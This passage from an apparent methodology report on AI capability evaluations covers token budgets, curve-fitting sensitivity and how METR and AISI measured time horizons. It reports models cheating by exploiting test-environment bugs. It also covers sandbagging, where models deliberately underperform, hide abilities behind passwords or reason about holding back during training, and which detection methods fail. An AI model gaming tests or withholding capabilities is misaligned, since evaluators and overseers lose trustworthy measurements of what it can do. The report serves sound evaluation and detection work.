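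### A stopping rule for each difficulty band

One set of runs is enough to measure the success rate at different token budgets. The evaluator gives every run the largest affordable budget and records the token count at which it first succeeds. The success rate at a budget of 5 million tokens, for example, is the share of runs that succeeded within 5 million tokens. This assumes that the scaffold doesn't tell the model its token limit, since a model told that it has few tokens may work differently.

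McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has flattened from its last doubling. Let *y*(*B*) be the percentage of success at the largest budget *B*. The rate of growth at the end of the curve is

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The paper counts growth as weak if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the cyber tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

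The rule works less well for a single difficulty band. With 30 tasks run six times each, one extra success in the last doubling adds 0.56 points and makes *g* about 1.8, so the band passes only if the last doubling adds no successes. A doubling is also a short range for detecting growth. A curve that rises 10 points per tenfold increase rises only 3 points in its last doubling.

A more practical rule compares the model's success rate in each band at the largest budget with its rate at a tenth of that budget. The evaluator treats a band as readable if the tenfold increase added less than 5 percentage points and the model now succeeds in at least a fifth of its runs. Both cut-offs are matters of judgement. Near a 50% success rate, a 5-point gain raises the odds of success by a factor of about 1.2. With a slope of 1, the horizon changes by the same factor, which is well within the usual statistical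 error. The second condition excludes bands where the curve is flat only because the model hasn't yet begun to succeed.

Here is how the rule would apply to an invented model.

| Difficulty band | 500,000 tokens | 5 million | 50 million | Gain from last tenfold increase | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 84% | 90% | 91% | 1 point | Yes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 50% | 68% | 71% | 3 points | Yes |
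| 4 to 16 hours | 10% | 30% | 48% | 18 points | No, still rising |
| 16 to 64 hours | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3 points | No, barely started |
| All bands together | 36% | 47% | 53% | 6 points | |

The score in the 4-to-16-hour band, where the model's 50% horizon lies, is still rising almost as fast as before, although the combined curve seems to be levelling off (it gained 11 points, then 6). An evaluator who looked only at the total could easily stop here and publish a horizon that another tenfold increase would lengthen.

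Even in a readable band, if none of 30 independent tasks needed the last tenfold increase, the true gain from it could still be as high as 10 points at 95% confidence. Ruling out a gain of 5 points would take 59 tasks, none of which needed that increase. Near a 50% score, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, so with 30 tasks per band the safety margin should include a factor of at least 1.5 for missed elicitation, however flat the curve looks.

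If a band's score is still rising, the evaluator should raise the budget again. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Four bands of 30 tasks, with six runs per task, would come to 720 runs and about $7,200. A lone criminal could also afford $60, so it is reasonable to assume an attacker could have a budget of this size. If the evaluator can't afford the next increase, the report should give the band's score as a lower bound, together with the slope of the curve. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, and on "minimum informative budgets", at which more compute no longer extends what a model can do.

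AISI describes another way to choose a budget, proposed by Irregular. The evaluator picks the budget with the lowest cost per success, counting the cost of failed attempts. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but a poor way to choose a budget for showing that a model can't do something. Suppose a run costs $0.40 at 2 million tokens and $10 at 50 million, and the success rates are 5% and 30%, as in AISI's earlier example. Each success then costs $8 at the smaller budget and $33 at the larger one. An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would understate the success rate by 25 percentage points, though an attacker who needs to succeed only once against a valuable target would pay the $33.

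### What a plateau leaves open

A flat curve shows that more tokens of the same kind no longer help, but the model may still score higher if the tokens are used differently. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Yet when McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten separate attempts and counted a task as passed if any attempt succeeded, the pass rate rose from 50% to 78%. To benefit from this, a user would have to recognise the best of the ten answers, which is often easy in hacking but isn't easy in medicine.

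Splitting the token budget across separate attempts doesn't always help, though. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse that way than when they used the whole budget on one long run. Evaluators who have tried only one method can't assume that the other would give the same result.

The testing software can also make the score stop rising. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and very few because it had used up its tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model toward a new approach might have kept some of those runs productive. Turn or time limits have a similar effect when they stop a run before its token limit. The evaluator should therefore check why failed runs ended before attributing a plateau to the model.

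All the models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A better scaffold could raise the whole curve, as Project Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo. Further training could do the same. It is also one of the main ways to test for sandbagging, in which a model holds back and may produce a plateau that looks just like a genuine one.

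Evaluators can try at least one substantially different scaffold on the development tasks and compare the scores at which the two plateau. If the scores agree, the evaluator has some reason to think that the scaffold isn't the main limit. If they differ by, say, 15 points, that gap is a rough guide to how much a third scaffold might add. The allowance for missed elicitation has to cover any remaining shortfall.

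### What readers need to know about the setup

Readers can't judge any of this unless the evaluator describes the setup, and most published studies don't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields including medicine, law, coding, education and science. They could obtain the full text of about a quarter, and used a language model to check which settings each paper reported.

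Of 3,052 papers for which the relevant settings could be identified, only 36, or 1.2%, reported all of them. About 72% described their prompting strategy, and 18% gave the date of the test. Only 21% of the papers on models with an optional reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and fewer than 6% of those on models that can use tools stated whether the model had any. The share of papers reporting all relevant settings has risen slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

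Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how omissions could compound. They start with a score of 81% on a software benchmark and apply nine downgrades to the setup, which reduce the score to 10%. Only three of the reductions come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also involved a change of model. The example therefore shows how losses might multiply, but not how large they are.

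The audit covers applied academic research. Companies that test for dangerous capabilities may report more carefully, but there is reason to doubt it. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported scores on the benchmarks in their study, including AI companies' own documents. They found no token limit reported in 69% of the sources, no time limit in 77%, and no number of runs per task in 56%. Some of these tests may have had no limit, but readers can't tell.

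Gringras and Salahshoor ask authors for at least the exact model version, the kind of capability they claim to measure, and whether reasoning was on, which takes about two sentences. A report on dangerous capabilities needs considerably more:

- the model version, the date of testing, the reasoning setting, and whether the developer had trained this version to comply with harmful requests
- the scaffold, prompts and tools, how the evaluator chose them, and which alternatives did worse
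- how many development tasks the evaluator used, and anything that changed after the freeze
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost for each run, and the number of runs per task
- how many answers the model could submit, what it learned after each, and whether the score counts the first answer, the last or any correct one
- success against budget for each difficulty band, with the number of tasks and the gain from the last tenfold increase
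- the share of failed runs that ended in a refusal, a repeated answer, a software fault or an exhausted budget
- how many runs reviewers rescored because the model had cheated
- which attacker the setup represents, and what that attacker could do that the evaluator did not try

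## Recognising a reading taken outside the reliable range

An evaluator can end up with a number that means very little even after choosing the tasks well, eliciting the model carefully and describing the setup in full. The fitting software returns a horizon in hours and minutes whether the estimate rests on a hundred tasks or five. Three results from the first half of 2026 show how this happens. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on the shape of the fitted curve and on a handful of tasks. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. AISI could calculate horizons for the newest models on its cyber tasks only by restricting how much the models could read and write.

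### Claude Opus 4.6 and the choice of curve

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. No task in its set took longer than 30 hours, which is only two and a half times the estimate and well short of the four times that usually gives enough failures to locate a horizon.

An error in METR's software showed that the data only loosely constrained this estimate. Until 3 March 2026, the software mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Most of the results lie toward the middle of the scale and constrain the curve there, so the curve pivots around that point when it is flattened. Flattening therefore lengthens the horizon of a strong model, which crosses 50% to the right of the pivot, and shortens the horizon of a weak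 model, which crosses to the left.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might also have moved the estimate, which he recalled as about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the same results. Some gave all models a common slope. Others allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks, or assumed no particular shape and averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. The table shows four of the curves, with and without the 34 tasks that have public descriptions. METR reports the first row directly. The other rows are approximate because they are calculated backward from its noise-corrected figures.

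| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model (METR's usual curve) | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| The same, with success never above 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.0 hours |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 7.5 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours |

The shared slope, which also best predicts results on unseen task families, put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours instead of 12. Applying that curve to only the private tasks lowers the estimate to 5.8 hours, less than half the published figure. An evaluator who varies one choice at a time would miss this combined drop. Noisy human-time labels seem to cause part of the disagreement between the four curves, since they agree to within about 15% once METR corrects for the noise.

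All of these figures fall inside METR's 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which curve to fit, because METR fits the same kind of curve to every resample. Most of the alternative analyses lower the estimate, while the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

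### Why a better score lowered the estimate

In METR's oddest result, mentioned earlier, changing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but raised its 80% horizon from a little over 1 hour to more than 2.

These horizons are enough to reconstruct both curves. The slope is about 0.6 for the real results and about 0.95 for the altered ones, which gives the following chances of success.

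| Human-time label | Real results (*h* = 12 hours) | Short failures changed to successes (*h* = 9 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 64% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves cross at a task length of about 5 hours. The altered results give higher chances of success for shorter tasks, as expected, but lower chances for longer ones, although nothing about the long tasks changed.

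This happens because maximum-likelihood fitting heavily penalises a curve for outcomes it makes very unlikely. A failure on a 1-minute task has a probability of 1.9% on the flatter curve and 0.25% on the steeper one, so one such failure favours the flatter curve by a factor of about 7.5. A failure on a 30-hour task favours the steeper curve by a factor of only 1.2, so it would take about eleven of them to outweigh one failure on a 1-minute task.

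A few failures on trivial tasks can flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed those failures, the curve could follow the steeper decline in the rest of the data. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because it was closest to the upper end of the task set. Weaker models fail many long tasks, and those failures constrain the curve at long task lengths.

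METR found that leaving out its 66 shortest tasks, which take people seconds, changed time horizons by less than 10%. The failures that distort the estimate are therefore probably on tasks that take people a few minutes. An evaluator should read the transcripts of these failures first, because a misleading instruction in a 5-minute task could add hours to a strong model's estimate.

### When one kind of task carries the estimate

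The drop to 7.2 hours without the public tasks came almost entirely from removing the five RE-Bench problems. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the share of successful runs on four of these problems rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100%.

METR ran simple checks and saw no sign that the model had memorised the problems. The model had also done well on similar optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests, so the higher estimate appears to reflect a real improvement. The two estimates are for the same model on different mixes of tasks.

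Which figure to use depends on the risk. Optimising machine-learning code is a large part of automating AI research, so an evaluator concerned with that risk has good reason to include RE-Bench. For most other risks, a horizon that falls by 40% when five optimisation problems are removed is a poor summary of what the model can do.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same task set. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It suspects that the prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat.

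METR calculated the 50% horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Seven months earlier, counting cheating runs as successes had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of only 1.4.

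An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating can matter so much. A model attempts a 20-hour task six times, cheating in four runs, succeeding honestly in one and failing honestly in one. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded and 83% if cheating counts as success. The corresponding odds of success are 0.2, 1 and 5. If results on the other long tasks are similar and the slope is 1, each step from one rule to the next multiplies the horizon by 5.

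If the model cheats in all six runs, discarding them leaves no results for that task. METR lost several informative long tasks this way. A task is most informative when the model succeeds about 50% of the time, and for a model this strong, only long tasks come near that rate. The remaining results come disproportionately from tasks the model passes easily, which are compatible with almost any long time horizon. This is why the upper end of the interval reached 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

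Discarding runs in which the model cheated can also bias the estimate. If a model cheats mainly when an honest attempt is going badly, discarding those runs leaves the ones that went well and makes the estimated horizon too long. If it cheats whenever it notices an opportunity, including on tasks it could have done honestly, discarding those runs introduces much less bias. METR's usual rule is then misleading, because it records failures on tasks within the model's ability.

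Counting cheating as failure gives a sensible lower bound on the model's ability, as long as reviewers catch all the cheating. That bound can support a claim that the model is capable, but using it to claim inability is risky, since the model may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. The best remedy is to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. In a cyber evaluation, the cheating may be evidence of ability, because finding a hole in a test environment takes some of the skill the evaluation is meant to measure.

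### How METR judged the model without a usable number

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, that it would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR drew these conclusions from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

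The trend gives some reason to doubt the most extreme reading, 270 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 to 270 takes about 18 months, and only about four had passed. At the low end, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put OpenAI's most capable model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. Neither comparison helps much in determining whether the true figure was closer to 15 hours or 50.

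A weakness of this kind of argument is that it assumes the new model follows the trend, which is part of what the evaluation is supposed to test. The benchmark scores are better evidence on this point because they measure the model itself, but in this case its developer, OpenAI, supplied them. OpenAI also reviewed METR's report before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

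### AISI's cyber horizons and the token cap

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates 80% horizons on self-contained security tasks such as reverse engineering and breaking into web applications. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI gave each model 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

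The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt despite the token cap. GPT-5.5 completed five in every attempt, and the sixth in every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Fitting the success curve requires failures on the harder tasks to show where performance declines. If a model passes everything, a longer *h* always makes the results more likely, so no value of *h* fits best. With the cap, models fail often enough for AISI to calculate a horizon, but for the two newest models the upper end of the interval is still very high.

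Six perfect results are also weaker evidence than they look. A model with a true success rate of 80% would pass six independent tasks in a row 26% of the time. An evaluator needs 14 straight passes on independent tasks of that length to show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 80%, and five to show with the same confidence that it is above 50%.

The cap still lets AISI compare models. Every model gets the same budget and scaffold, so a difference in their horizons reflects the models rather than the test conditions. AISI can also follow the trend over time. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. ErnestScribbler similarly found that the growth rate in METR's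 data was far more stable than the horizons.

Even the comparison is imperfect, because the cap limits newer models more, as they gain more from additional tokens. The trend under the cap may therefore understate how fast full ability is growing.

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the evaluation doesn't estimate the model's full ability. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens in other experiments, 40 times as many, and expects that larger budgets would improve performance further. An attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million. A horizon measured under the cap is therefore comparable only with a threshold that the developer set under the same cap.

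AISI got more information about the strongest models from its cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. On the second range, "Cooling Tower", the same version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10. AISI also records how many steps each attempt completes, so failed attempts also show how far the model got. Two ranges are too few to estimate a time horizon, and both simulate undefended networks to which the attacker already has access. But the strongest models still fail some attempts on them, which is no longer true of the six longest tasks in the main set.

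### Five checks on a reading

An evaluator can check for all of these problems before publishing a horizon. The checks can use existing runs if the evaluator has recorded when each run first succeeded and which runs involved cheating.

| Check | What to calculate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks above the estimate | The number of independent tasks longer than the horizon, and the pass rate on the longest | Fewer than ten such tasks, none four times as long as the horizon, or a pass rate above 50% on the longest |
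| Spread across fits | The horizon with the model's own slope, with a shared slope and with a curve of no fixed shape | The highest is more than 1.25 times the lowest, or changing failures on very short tasks into successes lowers the horizon |
| Dependence on one family | The horizon after removing each task family in turn | Any removal changes it by a factor of more than 1.25 |
| Token budget | The horizon at the full budget and at a tenth of it | The two differ by a factor of more than 1.25 |
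| Scoring rules | The horizon with cheating runs as failures, discarded, and as successes | The highest is more than 1.25 times the lowest |

The cut-offs are matters of judgement. A factor of 1.25 is well above the 5% to 10% by which most models' horizons moved when METR removed its public tasks, and well below the usual statistical error. If a model passes half of 30 independent tasks near its horizon, removing one task changes its odds of success by only about 7%. A change of 25% from removing one family means either that the family is very large or that the evaluator has too few tasks at that level.

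For an 80% horizon, the evaluator should apply the same checks around the 80% level. The first check requires tasks long enough for the pass rate to fall clearly below 80%. AISI's six longest tasks did not meet this requirement for Mythos Preview.

A reading can fail the second check well below the ceiling. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's published 95% intervals. This happened because difficulty hardly rises over the stretch of task lengths from 2 to 30 minutes. An evaluator can find such stretches by plotting the actual pass rate in each band of difficulty next to the fitted curve.

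The same plot shows whether human time predicts success at all. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little connection between the two on video-understanding tasks. No curve can give a meaningful horizon from results like those. The evaluator can still use Nguyen and Fithian's method to compare models by a general ability score, without converting it to hours. On METR's software tasks, these scores match the published horizons almost exactly after rescaling.

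### Point, interval, lower bound or no number

A single figure is appropriate when the reading passes all five checks. It still needs a statistical interval, because the checks detect whether the reading depends on particular choices but do not reduce sampling error.

The headline result should be an interval when the estimated horizon depends on the choice of curve or on one task family, the scoring rule makes little difference, and the model fails enough long tasks to keep the upper end finite. This range should cover both the statistical interval and the results of the alternative analyses, which for Opus 4.6 gives 5 to 66 hours. Lee notes that METR's staff urged readers not to treat its latest results as definitive, but readers can easily ignore this advice when a chart shows a dot at 12 hours.

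Whether such a wide interval is useful depends on the claim. Its upper end of 66 hours is below the 167 hours of a month-long task, and would remain so even if better elicitation raised it by a factor of 2.5. The same result can't show that the model is safe if the threshold is 40 hours. A wide interval can also be enough to correct a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a METR employee's January 2026 forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, the employee considered that forecast much too conservative, though they didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

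When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the evaluator should report a lower bound. METR did this for an early version of Mythos Preview, reporting a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". On the same day in May 2026, it added both the model and its warning about readings above 16 hours to its measurements page. With a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1, a model would still pass 35% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the set, so METR had no tasks that such a model would nearly always fail.

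The lower bound reported for Mythos Preview means that the model succeeds at least half the time on tasks that would take people roughly 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the result as success on some tasks of that length, which is a much weaker statement because a model with a 4-hour horizon would also pass a few of them. The evaluator should give the number of independent tasks behind the bound and avoid plotting it as an ordinary point when fitting a trend.

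A lower bound can't support a claim that a model lacks a capability. To support that claim, the evaluator needs harder tasks or another kind of evidence. Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks in November 2026, and these may allow METR to replace some lower bounds with estimates, if those estimates pass the same checks.

The clearest case for withholding a headline number is when equally defensible scoring rules put the model on opposite sides of the threshold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's usual rule gave an interval that ended at 40 hours, far below the 167-hour threshold, while counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Averaging the two would produce a figure that no scoring rule supports. The evaluator should publish the result under each rule, explain why they differ, and base any conclusion about safety on other evidence.

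A missing number can mislead readers. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it trusts, but it also skips some models because it lacks staff time. An August 2026 copy of its measurements page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon, and outsiders could not tell from the list whether METR had tried and failed to measure them or had never tested them.

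## Testing for capabilities the model withholds

A horizon can pass all five checks and still be far too low. The checks vary the evaluator's choices, but a model that fails certain tasks on purpose may fail them whatever the evaluator chooses, so evaluators need separate tests for sandbagging.

### Three causes of a low score

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because ordinary elicitation didn't bring the ability out, or because it held back. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests terms that help separate these cases. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself, so it could ask the model to translate French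 words like a professional but couldn't include a French-English dictionary.

In both missed elicitation and sandbagging, a model has a capability but doesn't exhibit it. The remedies differ because a better tool or a larger token budget helps a model that is trying, but may have no effect on one that is sandbagging.

Developers could cause sandbagging even in a model that isn't scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by AISI, that this could happen by accident, for example if a developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge with a method that only suppresses it. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on safety tests, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions.

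### Where holding back would stand out

Evaluators can notice sandbagging in a score only if they know roughly what score to expect. Suppose the invented model with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 1 deliberately fails a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise pass. With 30 independent tasks at each level, each attempted once, the average results would be as follows.

| Human-time label | Normal passes | Passes when holding back | Drop, in standard deviations |
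|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 28 | 21 | 5.5 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 18 | 2.7 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 4 or 5 | 0.7 |

On the 15-minute tasks, the evaluator would see nine failures where two are normal. On the 16-hour tasks, the model would lose one or two passes, which often happens by chance. Evaluators rarely know the normal pass rate in the boundary region. In the earlier comparison of two teams, better elicitation alone raised the number of passes there from 6 to 10, a bigger change than the sandbagging would cause. When AISI's researchers built models to test detection methods, they chose difficult tasks partly because mistakes on those would seem more plausible.

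Redwood Research argues that developers can sometimes use a model's pattern of successes and failures across difficulty levels to show that sandbagging is unlikely. Models usually do better on easier problems, so failing easy tasks while passing hard ones would be unusual. A model that held back on only a few tasks would leave a noticeable gap in its results. If it held back across a whole field, such as research, it would be working against the engineers trying to improve its performance in that field.

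This argument is weak when nobody can predict the pattern. Redwood's example is a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a monitoring tool. Nobody knows how good to expect a model to be at that, so a low score wouldn't look suspicious. Month-long tasks have much the same problem.

A drop below the trend from one model to the next is another possible sign of withholding, but only if the drop is large. A model that halved its measured horizon would fall one doubling behind the trend, or about four months at recent rates, and statistical error alone could easily produce a drop of that size.

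*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they have enough information about their situation. They were limited by their readiness to act on such a plan, rather than their ability to think of one. Redwood had also taken some reassurance from the belief that models of the time could barely reason about sandbagging, but that belief is now out of date.

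On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can check for withheld capabilities by looking for scores well below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this method from neuropsychologists, who use it to catch patients faking an impairment. Someone who knows none of the answers scores near chance, so a score well below that means the person knew some answers and avoided them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 17 or fewer right only about 4% of the time.

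When told to underperform, the small models in that study favoured certain answer positions rather than scoring below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines this pattern as a possible warning sign, but acknowledges that a sophisticated model might not show it.

Larger models sometimes score below chance. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four larger models prompts that encouraged wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B then got only 6.5% of a set of school science questions right, compared with about 25% for guessing. But checking for below-chance scores doesn't work on long agentic tasks, because guessing at a 16-hour programming task scores zero and no model can score lower.

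### Password-locked models

Nobody knows the true ability of a model that might be sandbagging, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have hidden an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this purpose in 2024. They trained a model to perform at full strength when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. Because they could measure that ability with the password, they knew how much each method missed.

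"Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models" studied models of about 7 billion parameters that were trained to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The main method for recovering the hidden abilities was supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, called demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred, possibly because each multiple-choice answer carries little information.

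The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their full ability, however many examples they trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit weapons-related and cyber skills. Fine-tuning also didn't fully recover the models' ability to explain bugs, probably because they couldn't imitate the reference answers well.

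If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can score answers, they can use reinforcement learning instead. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and bug explanation. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced few good attempts to reinforce because it was imitating a very weak model.

These results may overstate how easily fine-tuning removes a lock, because the researchers had added the lock late, by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this on a toy task with tiny models, including some locked from the start of training. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations, but fine-tuning still unlocked them.

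According to Taylor and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues used a second kind of training in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) to make the locks on the models' hidden abilities more robust. Fine-tuning could still recover those abilities, but steering, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity, failed on the models with stronger locks.

### An auditing game

Unlike the researchers in the password experiments, evaluators of a new model don't know whether it is withholding capabilities. To test how well evaluators could detect this, Taylor and colleagues ran a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a trigger was present. A blue team had to identify the underperforming models. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, then another 80 person-hours in which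 it could also train the models.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, slightly worse than chance. In the first phase, it suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar fit for deployment, although Cedar was sandbagging on many tasks. The rules rewarded confident predictions, so the team may have overstated its suspicions.

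Much of the difficulty came from not knowing how well each model should perform. One honest model, Yew, was a small model padded to look larger, and the blue team found its weak performance suspicious. Automated transcript analysis flagged another honest model partly because its score of 49.9% on a science test was so close to 50%.

Prompting was no more reliable, because honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones under the sixteen system prompts the team tried, which included Bible verses. Probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged Cedar. But they also responded to harmless habits the red team had trained into some models, such as overusing double negatives, so the blue team didn't trust them.

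The blue team's most effective method was to train the model repeatedly on one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task from the test. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password, with the largest gains on the tests where it had been sandbagging most. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, the other sandbagging model, which held back only on hacking challenges. After the game, the same method raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points.

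However, honest models improved too, by up to 10 points on tests other than tic-tac-toe. Part of this improvement may come from the procedure, because the team kept the stage of training that gave the largest gain on the test itself, which exaggerates gains for every model. An evaluator can avoid this by using separate development tasks to choose the stage.

False alarms matter because sandbagging may be rare. Suppose one model in twenty sandbags, and a test flags 90% of those models and 20% of honest ones. Only about 19% of the flagged models would be sandbagging. The game was too small to estimate the real rates, since Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial round. They conclude that removing sandbagging is currently more practical than detecting it.

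Training a model to stop sandbagging requires demonstrations of the right tasks. Training Cedar on one kind of task raised its scores on others, but training Oak on other tasks barely raised its hacking score. Training them to stop refusing harmful requests didn't recover hidden ability in either model. Earlier studies had more success recovering hidden ability through training, often with training tasks much closer to the test. A helpful-only model can therefore still be sandbagging, especially if it holds back on only a few kinds of task.

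### When training fails to recover the ability

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen good attempts that the model makes. Jang and colleagues built models that held back during this training on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly recovered them. An evaluator therefore can't treat a score that stays flat during reinforcement learning as proof that the ability is absent. Monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could also detect these models, as could adding random noise to their weights.

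Noise is a limited test for withheld capabilities. It may raise a model's score by disrupting the withholding before it damages the ability. When AISI's researchers tried this after their game, the best score under noise was on average 9% higher than normal on tasks where the models held back, and 4% higher on tasks where they didn't. With a gap that small, it would be hard to tell whether an unknown model was holding back.

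Fine-tuning can also give very different results from one run to the next. In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues reported an experiment in which they told Qwen3-32B to underperform on school science questions and fine-tuned it five times for each number of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Average accuracy after fine-tuning | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 32 points |
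| 8 | 79% | 25 points |
| 16 | 92% | 1 point |

An evaluator who trained the model only once on four demonstrations could easily have underestimated its knowledge by a wide margin. Results were much steadier with sixteen demonstrations, but one test of one model isn't enough to establish a general rule.

On two password-locked Mistral models, simple prompting worked better than fine-tuning. Starting the model's answer with a phrase that commits it to answering correctly produced accuracies of 57% and 50%, while full fine-tuning averaged 28% and 18%. The fine-tuning results differ greatly from AISI's finding that one demonstration was enough, which may be because the models and training procedures were different. Evaluators should try both methods and use the higher score.

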